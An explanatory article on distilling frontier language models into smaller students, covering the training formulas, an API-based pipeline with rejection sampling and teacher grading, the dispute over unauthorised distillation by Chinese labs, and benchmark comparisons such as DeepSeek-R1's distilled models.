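# Distillation from frontier AI models: how close it brings rivals, what it costs, and whether a halt would cap it

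## What is distillation, and how does it differ from copying a model?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger or more capable, and developers usually want a student that does much of what the teacher does at a lower cost. Google researchers named the technique in 2015, and the major AI companies now routinely use it on their own models. It became the subject of an international dispute after American companies, and in September 2026 American security agencies, accused Chinese developers of training on American models without permission.

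### How developers make a language model

The models in this dispute are language models, programs that produce text and computer code by predicting it piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are short words, fragments of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A very large set of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, determines the probabilities.

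Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the training program runs the model on trillions of words, many of them from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of language and fact but only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question.

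Post-training covers everything after that, and turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers the developer provides. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, the training program scores them, and the better ones become more likely. Where the task allows it, the score comes from a verifier, a check such as a unit test for code or the known answer to a sum. Many recent models write out long step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Providers often hide this trace from users.

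Most frontier models (the most capable at a given time) stay on computers that the models' owners control, and customers' programs send requests and receive text through an application programming interface, or API. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a small model to get better at word problems. The developer asks the teacher how long a pump needs to move 1,500 litres if it fills a 900-litre tank in 12 minutes. The teacher returns a short solution showing that the pump moves 900 ÷ 12 = 75 litres a minute, so it needs 1,500 ÷ 75 = 20 minutes. The developer stores the question and solution as a pair and fine-tunes the student on it.

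In that step the student receives the question and the teacher's solution up to some point, say as far as "1,500 ÷ 75 =", and assigns probabilities to the next token. The teacher wrote 20. If the student gave 20 a probability of 0.10, the training program records an error of −ln 0.10, about 2.30, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. At a probability of 0.50 the error would be 0.69, and at certainty it would be zero. The program does this for every token of the solution and adds up the errors:

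L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the question, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's solution, and p is the probability that the student gives each token. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The formula would be the same if a human tutor had written the solution, but a model can write hundreds of thousands of solutions.

Training on one pair changes the student almost not at all, but after many thousands of pairs it can start to solve similar problems that aren't in the collection. It can also pick up the teacher's mistakes, because the formula rewards agreement with the teacher whether or not the teacher is right. A developer who already knows that the answer is 20 can throw out wrong solutions before training. The developer never sees any of the teacher's weights during this process.

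### From output probabilities to reasoning traces

Distillation was originally meant to save computation. Averaging the predictions of many separate models gives better results than any one of them, but takes too much computation to run for large numbers of users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google wanted one small network that behaved like the whole group. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that such a transfer could work, and the Google team generalised the method.

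Their central observation was that a classifier's output contains more than its top choice. A network that looks at a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but it gives "carrot" a far smaller one. That ordering carries information about how the network generalises, and a student that trains only on the correct label never receives it. So Hinton and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's full list of probabilities, which they named soft targets. Very small probabilities barely affect the training error, and they therefore flattened the list first, using a number T that they called the temperature:

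qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In this formula, zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i and qᵢ is the resulting probability. With invented scores of 5 for car, 2 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent. At T = 5 they are about 52, 29 and 19 per cent, which gives the student something to learn from the two wrong answers. The student trains at the high temperature but runs at T = 1 after training.

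On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, with ordinary training, made 146. When the smaller network also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. The team then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, but only after the researchers corrected its bias against that digit, using a correction tuned on the test set itself. In speech recognition, averaging ten models raised accuracy on individual slices of audio, and a single student kept more than 80 per cent of that gain.

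All this assumes the developer can read the teacher's probabilities. But the term "distillation" has also been used more broadly. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year, used it for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. As language models spread, the term came to cover looser methods. By 2026, according to the legal commentator Bahrad Sokhansanj in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), it included training on pairs of prompts and answers, training on reasoning traces where a developer can get them, and using a strong model as the judge in another model's reinforcement learning. A closely related method is on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher scores it token by token.

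Stanford's Alpaca made the text-only version of distillation famous. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce similar ones. They ended up with 52,000 pairs, for less than $500 in API fees. They then fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, on them, which took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

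That near-tie is limited evidence because the judges had built the model, the comparison was small, and the team itself said the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. Alpaca also hallucinated more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974. Researchers soon asked whether models trained this way had acquired the teacher's ability or mainly its style. The $600 covered only the last stage of training, since Meta had already paid for the pretraining.

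In 2025 attention moved from answers to reasoning traces, which give a student more to imitate. In the pump problem, the bare answer "20" gives it one number, while the full working gives it a target at every step, including the choice of what to calculate first. The model that did most to spread the practice was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. According to the reconstruction in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek then used about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems, to fine-tune existing Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights.

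DeepSeek also tried running reinforcement learning directly on a model with 32 billion weights. That model solved 47.0 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition at the first attempt, while the distilled model of the same size solved 72.6 per cent. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, likewise reports the project's conclusion that small models did better with distillation than when they learned on their own. This gave anyone with a modest budget a strong reason to look for reasoning traces. The companies that own the strongest models have since made traces harder to get. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

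### Weight theft, compression and everyday use

Stealing a model in the literal sense means taking its weights, which is a different act from distillation and has a different result. Public debate often describes distillation as stealing a model, and a bill before the US Congress is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explained the difference to American senators (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A thief has to obtain a file that is probably several terabytes in size. The thief then has all the model's capabilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and can modify the model at will.

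A copied model is comparatively easy to run. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a single cluster of a few to run. A distiller, by contrast, can only send prompts to the teacher model and collect the text it returns. The distiller must supply a base model, choose the questions, pay for the answers and do the training, and the quality of the resulting new model depends on all four. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace certain phases of development but cannot take a model wholesale. Sokhansanj, who is much less alarmed about Chinese distillation than most officials in Washington, describes the mechanism in the same way. Whatever one thinks of the conduct, calling it "theft" is misleading about how distillation works.

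Compressing one's own model is closer to what Hinton and colleagues had in mind. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers faster, cheaper models. Because Google owns both teacher and student, it can read every probability the teacher assigns, use the hidden traces and run as many queries as its chips allow, all without anyone's consent. An outsider who trains on the same teacher through an API applies the same principle with much poorer data.

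Everyday use is harder to separate from distillation, because the two can look identical to the provider. An engineer who asks an AI assistant to repair a program, and then puts the repaired program into a product, has not trained a model. If the engineer's employer keeps the question and the repair and later fine-tunes a model on thousands of such records, that is distillation, even though each request was the same as before. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times, a former Alibaba engineer said the appeal is that the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. The investigation also found that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins.

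Providers therefore look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless alone, but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Such patterns are evidence about intent, but they can mislead, since a large customer may have good reasons for repetitive requests and a patient distiller may space its requests out to hide the pattern.

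### Permission, and what a halt would mean

Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to the technique itself. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" in the same announcement where it accuses three Chinese laboratories of abusing it. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the American agencies' advisory of September 2026 also accepts it as a useful research method. Academics routinely distil commercial models, and Toner observes that people largely regard this as legitimate so long as the researchers do not try to build a commercial competitor. Distillation also happens between American companies. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and added that AI companies generally do this to each other.

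The dispute over distillation is about permission. OpenAI's terms already barred using its outputs to develop competing models when the Stanford group built Alpaca, which is one reason the group restricted Alpaca to academic research. Unauthorised distillation is distillation that the teacher's provider forbids. Anthropic also uses the word "illicit", and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* uses "adversarial". These adjectives differ in tone but refer to the same thing, and none describes a separate training method.

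Unauthorised distillation has also entered the debate over whether to slow AI down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its progress. His requests included preventing unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Others want a halt, meaning a binding stop on developing models more capable than those that already exist. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the computing power anyone may use to train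 a model and restricts research towards more capable systems. People could still use today's AI. They want the agreement to cover every country because they estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Developers who rely on distillation improve partly because the leading developers keep releasing better models to use as teachers, and a halt by the leaders would end that supply. But followers could still query the existing teachers. How much a halt held them back would depend on how close a student model can come to a teacher that no longer improves, and whether it can surpass it.

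## How does a developer train on a model it can reach only through an API?

An API usually returns only text, so most of the developer's work is choosing prompts and converting the answers into training data.

A hypothetical developer wants a small model to write better Python and has collected 10,000 coding problems. Each comes with unit tests, short programs that run a proposed solution and compare its results with the correct ones. One problem is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. All the figures in this example are invented.

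### From problems to a trained student

The developer first sets aside 500 problems for the final test, leaving 9,500 for training. The choice of training problems can have a surprisingly large effect. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a training set for reasoning models. For each comparison, the team assembled 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same Qwen model with 7 billion weights on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science. Among 27 sources of coding questions, the best produced a student that scored about 17 points higher than the worst. Mixing the two best sources worked better than mixing sixteen. Keeping the harder questions also helped. The team identified these by asking a cheap model to rate their difficulty or by picking the questions that drew the longest answers.

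Next the developer sends each of the 9,500 problems to the teacher four times, which yields 38,000 answers. The four answers to a problem differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. Asking repeatedly helps with hard problems. If the teacher solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.2, that is 59 per cent with four attempts and 97 per cent with sixteen. Guha and colleagues chose sixteen answers per question after finding that fewer questions with many answers each did about as well as more questions with one answer each.

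Then the developer runs the tests. Some of the teacher's answers to the list problem sort the list and take the second-to-last entry, `sorted(xs)[-2]`. That works on [1, 2, 3], but on [5, 5, 3] it returns 5 when the right answer is 3. Other answers remove repeated numbers first, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, and pass. The developer keeps only the answers that pass, which is called rejection sampling. Suppose 24,700 answers, or 65 per cent, survive.

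The student will now imitate only the teacher's successful attempts, which are a better target than its average output. But the training set overrepresents easy problems, because those yield four good answers each, while the 1,300 problems the teacher never solved drop out. Capping the number of answers per problem partly corrects this. The filter also catches only the errors that the tests expose. If no test had contained a repeated number, the faulty program would have passed.

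Where no tests exist, developers compare the result with a known answer, keep the answer that most attempts agree on, or ask another model to judge. It is unclear how much these checks help. When Guha and colleagues filtered mathematics answers with a GPT model as the checker, the student averaged 40.0, against 41.6 after a random selection of the same size. None of their filters gave a significant gain in any subject, and they dropped the step. One possible reason is that a long reasoning trace with a wrong answer still contains many sound steps. Their finding is about fine-tuning on such traces, and I don't expect it to hold in reinforcement learning, where a wrong score pushes the student directly towards wrong behaviour.

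The developer then removes duplicates. Near-identical examples waste training time, and a training problem that closely resembles one of the 500 test problems would inflate the final score. *Lion* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which trained a small model on ChatGPT's answers, accepted a new prompt only if its overlap with every earlier one was below 0.7 on a standard measure of shared word sequences. Guha and colleagues removed examples that resembled their benchmarks, although removing repeated questions within the training set made no clear difference. In the Python project, this step removes 4,700 near-copies and leaves 20,000 pairs of problem and program.

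The developer fine-tunes the student on these pairs and runs it on the 500 reserved problems. Suppose it solved 150 before training and solves 215 now. A careful developer also tests skills the training set didn't cover, since fine-tuning can damage them. They also look at which problems the student still fails, because those suggest what to ask the teacher next.

### What the training program minimises

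Most of what developers call distillation uses one of three formulas, which differ in what they require from the teacher. Suppose that in the list problem, after the text "sorted(", the teacher gives the token "set" a probability of 0.9 and "xs" 0.1, while the student gives "set" 0.2 and "xs" 0.8.

Classic distillation compares the two lists of probabilities at every position:

L = Σₙ Σᵥ pₜ(v | cₙ) · ln[pₜ(v | cₙ) / pₛ(v | cₙ)]

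Here cₙ is the context at position n, which is the prompt plus all the tokens before that position. The index v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and pₜ and pₛ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero only when the two models' probabilities agree. For the position after "sorted(" it is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), about 1.15.

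Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied this word by word to machine translation and then asked for something broader. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences:

L = −Σᵧ pₜ(y | x) · ln pₛ(y | x)

In this version x is the prompt and y runs over every possible answer, far too many to add up. Kim and Rush replaced the sum with a single answer, the most probable one that a search through the teacher's likeliest continuations could find. In one of their tests that answer carried on average only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability, yet the method worked well: their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. They also mentioned sampling from the teacher as an alternative, and that is what API users generally do:

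L ≈ −(1/K) · Σₖ ln pₛ(yₖ | x)

The answers y₁ to y_K are K samples of the teacher's text. This is the ordinary fine-tuning formula from the pump example, averaged over several answers. Sampling makes the signal noisier but doesn't change its direction. The teacher writes "set" nine times in ten, when the student's error is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and "xs" one time in ten, when the error is 0.22. The average error, 1.47, exceeds the 1.15 above by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so the same student minimises both.

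In both methods the student practises on text that somebody else wrote. When it runs on its own, it has to continue its own text, and after an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it is in a situation its training didn't include. Errors then build on errors. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, dealt with this through on-policy distillation, in which the student practises on its own text. The version in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* minimises

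L = E[Σₙ (ln pₛ(yₙ | cₙ) − ln pₜ(yₙ | cₙ))]

where E is the average over answers y that the student itself samples. The student writes a solution, the teacher model processes it once to give the probability of each token, and the training program subtracts one logarithm from the other. A reinforcement-learning update then makes tokens with a large difference less likely. If the student writes "xs" after "sorted(", the penalty is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, about 2.08, and it falls on the very token where the program goes wrong. A failed unit test would have told the training program only that something in the solution was wrong.

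Thinking Machines compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster reach positions that a beginner never will. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of your moves. In the company's example, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The method heavily penalized the phrases that began the wrong line of thought, but it did not penalize the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

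The on-policy formula also turns the KL around. Classic distillation weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the student pays for neglecting anything the teacher might write. A small student that tries to cover all of it can end up producing text the teacher almost never would. Weighting by the student's own probabilities avoids that, at the price of less varied output. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better direction depended on the task. They also showed how to add an ordinary reward, such as passing the unit tests:

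maximise (1 − α) · E[r(y)] − α · E[D(y)]

Here r is the reward, D is the divergence from the teacher on the student's answer, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. LMSYS (2026) built both the pure and the combined form into its training software. It transferred a teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly to a student without using a task reward. Fu, Huang and colleagues list the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among those whose developers have reported using on-policy distillation or something close to it.

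### Which methods work without token probabilities

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the teacher must supply | Is text alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, token-level distillation | Teacher, or people | Probabilities across the vocabulary at each position | No |
| Sequence-level distillation | Teacher | Complete answers | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The probability of each token the student wrote | No |
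| Teacher as grader | Student | Scores or criteria in words | Yes |

*SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation from text, assumes that developers can in practice get only text from models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Whether an API also returns token probabilities depends on the model and its settings. In mid-2025 Microsoft said the OpenAI reasoning models on its cloud did not support them, and GPT-5.4 returns them only when the customer switches reasoning off.

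Even an API that returns some probabilities may not return the ones a developer needs. It typically gives them only for the few most likely tokens in text the teacher has just written, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. Jia (2024), in *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models*, formally derives the same requirement, showing that stored teacher answers suffice for off-policy training but that on-policy training needs the teacher's response to any situation the student reaches. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that the on-policy direction of the KL divergence uses the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student ranks highest, which may be missing from the teacher's top few. The two models may also divide text into different tokens, so there is no simple way to match their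 probabilities.

For these reasons, a developer who wants on-policy distillation in the strict sense normally chooses an open-weight teacher. A developer who uses a closed teacher starts with sequence-level distillation and may then use the teacher as a grader.

### Why reasoning traces help, and what to do without them

As in the pump problem, a trace gives the student a target at every step. For a prompt x with final answer a, training on the answer alone minimises the error −ln p(a | x). With a reasoning trace r, the error becomes −ln p(r | x) − ln p(a | x, r). Most of the added predictions are easier than predicting the answer directly, because each follows from the text just before it. Given a new problem, the trained student writes out its own working and can use each step in the next.

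In the list problem, the finished program uses "set" but doesn't include the reason for it. A trace might show the teacher trying the obvious solution on [5, 5, 3], finding that it returns 5, and then adding the step that removes repeats. After training on enough such traces, the student may start testing awkward inputs on problems unrelated to lists. Besides DeepSeek's R1 project, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* names s1 and OpenThinker as projects that fine-tuned students on a teacher's reasoning.

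A stronger reasoning model can be a worse source of traces. Guha and colleagues trained better student models on traces from QwQ-32B, an open-weight Qwen model, than on traces from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored 9 points higher on one coding benchmark and 23 points higher on a set of engineering entrance questions. A developer therefore has to test several teachers on a small scale before paying for a large set of traces.

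A developer can still train on a model's answers if the provider shows nothing else, but how much is lost without the reasoning depends on the task. A 60-line program is itself a detailed worked solution, while the answer "20" to an arithmetic problem teaches a student model almost nothing about how to solve it. A summary of the reasoning adds the main ideas but omits steps the result depended on, so a student model trained on summaries may learn to skip those steps too.

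The student can also produce the missing reasoning itself. The developer has it attempt each problem several times with full working, checks the results against the unit tests or the teacher's stored answer, and fine-tunes it on the successful attempts. This is rejection sampling again, applied to the student's text, and the teacher supplies only reference answers. It works only on problems that the student sometimes solves. For harder ones, the developer can get full reasoning traces from an open-weight teacher, as Guha and colleagues did, and use the closed model for final answers.

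### The teacher as grader, task writer and demonstrator

Many useful tasks have no unit test. To train a student by reinforcement learning on explanations or legal summaries, a developer needs someone to score its attempts, and a strong model can do that through text alone. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, had the student write eight attempts at each problem and collected four answers from the teacher. The teacher model compared the two sets and drew up between four and twelve criteria with weights. It then checked each attempt against each criterion without any indication of who had written it. The reward for attempt i was the weighted share of criteria it met:

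rᵢ = Σₖ wₖvᵢₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vᵢₖ is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 otherwise. On one number-theory problem, a partly correct attempt met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, for a reward of 0.77. An attempt with an invented derivation earned 5 of 22, or 0.23. A judge that gave each attempt a single overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55, so fluent presentation hid much of the difference.

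Such grading can distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones better than token probabilities can. On a fixed set of attempts at competition problems, the criteria ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 35 per cent for the probability that the teacher gave the text. The teacher can assign a low probability to a correct solution if its style is unfamiliar. The training experiments used a single small student, with 4 billion weights, so it is unclear how far the advantage extends to larger ones.

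Having the teacher score every attempt requires repeated queries, and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) points to the substantial cost. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided the repeated queries by training their own critic. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts once, and trained the critic to score them above the student's by minimising −ln σ(dₜ − dₛ). Here dₜ and dₛ are the critic's scores for the teacher's and the student's answers, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. They then trained the student to raise the critic's score for its answers.

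The critic had to keep training alongside the student. When it was frozen, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps and began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. A more serious limitation is that the critic rewards answers for resembling the teacher's, whether or not they are correct. In Hong and colleagues' mathematics tests, the method added about 3 points on one competition, while their explicit criteria added about 41.

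A strong model can also write the tasks. In *Lion*, Jiang and colleagues had ChatGPT answer prompts, compare its answers with the student's, and write new prompts like those on which the student had done markedly worse. They added an equal number of new prompts modelled on the easier ones so that the student would not forget what it could already do. Three rounds, each adding 6,000 prompts, expanded Alpaca's original 52,000 to 70,000.

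Each reinforcement learning task needs a verifier as well as a question. In the Python project, the developer could ask the teacher for 5,000 new problems, each with tests and a reference solution. Perhaps 3,800 reference solutions pass their own tests, and the developer discards the other tasks as faulty. The student then attempts each remaining problem eight times. Problems with eight passes or eight failures give the training program nothing to compare, so the developer trains only on those with mixed results, which might number 2,100.

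Demonstrations of tool use are the third resource. In a record of a program repair, the teacher might open a file, run the tests, read the error, change two lines and run the tests again. The developer trains the student to produce the teacher's commands, but usually excludes the tools' replies from the training error. The student learns when to look something up and how to recover from a failed command, which a finished program doesn't show.

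Anthropic lists all three uses in its accusations against Chinese laboratories: grading against rubrics, generating tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and collecting examples of tool use and coding. This is the accuser's account, but the list makes technical sense because these resources help a student that goes on to learn from its own attempts. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the student already produces occasionally. If the student completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight contains a success less than 1 per cent of the time. If demonstrations raise its success rate to one in five, 83 per cent of batches contain one. The student can then learn from the verifier's score instead of imitating the teacher's answers.

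The resources also differ in how long they last. Tasks, tests, demonstrations and a trained critic are stored on the developer's computers, so the developer can keep using them after the provider closes the account. If a teacher grades each new attempt, the developer needs continued access to it. Once every attempt passes the existing tasks and criteria, they no longer distinguish better work from worse, and the developer needs harder ones.

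## How close to its teacher does a student get?

A student's final score doesn't show how much it learned from its teacher, because the student could already do something before training. A fairer measure is the share of the original gap that training closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (teacher's score − score before)

If a student's score rises from 40 to 70 and its teacher scores 80, the student has closed 30 points of the original 40-point gap, or 75 per cent. The share is negative when training makes the student worse. Shares calculated from published experiments range from well below zero to about 90 per cent. Much of that variation comes from the base model, the training data and the choice of test.

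### The imitators of 2023

After Alpaca, many developers believed that cheap imitation had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. The makers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT answers that people had already posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 per cent of the imitations as equal or better.

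However, the team found that training on the broad collection of conversations didn't improve the student's score on any benchmark it measured, including general knowledge and programming, and adding more conversations didn't help. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. After training, the student scored 15, so the gap widened by about 45 per cent.

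Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same base model on them. That model scored 27, closing 64 per cent of the gap. The 7-billion-weight model rose from 17 to 22 on the same data, closing 36 per cent.

The crowdworkers had mostly rewarded style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model used one 13 per cent of the time and the best-trained imitator 81 per cent, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The imitators also copied ChatGPT's authoritative tone. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, one imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was completely wrong.

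Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. The imitation data amounted to perhaps a thousandth of the pretraining data, which is too little to fill in what the base model had never learned. Using a larger base model raised the benchmark scores substantially. But the experiment covers only one way of distilling. The prompts were whatever users had happened to ask, the answers contained no long reasoning traces, and the researchers noted that better-chosen data or reinforcement learning might do more.

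### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models without applying reinforcement learning to the students. It used better data and much stronger base models than the imitators of 2023 had. *DeepSeek-R1* allows a comparison between the students and their teacher on four tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. Scores are the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

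| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
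| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

How close the smallest student appears to R1 depends on the test. It reached 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26 per cent on LiveCodeBench. MATH-500 is fairly easy, so it separates models poorly. GPT-4o, which doesn't write long reasoning traces, scored 74.6 on it but only 9.3 on AIME.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a close relative of the model from which DeepSeek made its student with 32 billion weights, scored 26.7 on AIME, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA Diamond. If those scores are taken as the student's starting point, distillation closed about 86 per cent of the gap to R1 on AIME, 77 per cent on MATH-500 and 58 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The student closed more of the gap on the maths tests, where a method of working matters most, than on the science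 questions, which also require a good deal of specialist knowledge.

DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning alone on tests other than AIME, as the last row of the table shows. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone went through more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science, but the distilled model of the same size still beat it on all four tests, by 17 points on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and got no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models' answers grew longer and more repetitive.

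R1 acquired its ability through reinforcement learning, starting from a base model with 671 billion weights, and the student then learned from R1's outputs. The student's result is therefore not evidence against reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also expected that adding reinforcement learning after distillation would raise the students' scores substantially, so the table does not show the highest scores they could reach.

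### How much was already in the base model

A thousand examples can be enough if the base model is strong. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini reasoning model solve them. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could answer, then picked 1,000 difficult ones from 50 subject areas. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these questions and Gemini's solutions took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

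On the 30 AIME problems, training raised the student's score from 8 correct answers to 15, while its teacher got 18. The researchers then raised the student's score to 17 with "budget forcing", in which software blocked the student whenever it tried to stop reasoning and added the word "Wait" so that it kept checking its work. Training alone closed 70 per cent of the gap with the teacher, and budget forcing brought that to 90 per cent. The gap was only ten problems, so a single lucky answer changes these shares by ten percentage points.

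The researchers graded only 53.6 per cent of the solutions in the training set as correct, so the student can hardly have gained so much by learning the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had seen large amounts of reasoning during pretraining and that the 1,000 examples merely activated an ability it already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this interpretation more firmly and describes reasoning as latent in the pretrained weights.

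Another pair of students supports the idea. Bespoke Labs, a data company, published 17,000 examples with traces from R1, and developers trained Qwen models of two sizes on them. The 32-billion-weight student scored 63.3 on AIME 2024 in a comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues. The 7-billion-weight student scored 14.3 when Guha and colleagues tested it, slightly below the 15.0 that the Qwen model of that size scores without this training. The same traces thus closed more than two thirds of the gap to R1 for the larger model and none of it for the smaller one. Small differences between the two teams' test procedures could not explain so large a contrast.

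An ability already in the base model may still have come partly from other companies' models. The web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, including step-by-step reasoning, and recent base models may have trained on it. To test for this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so could not have trained on its reasoning traces. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the instruction-tuned version, so some capacity for reasoning was evidently there without those traces. It is much harder to tell how much of a more recent base model's initial ability comes from earlier teachers.

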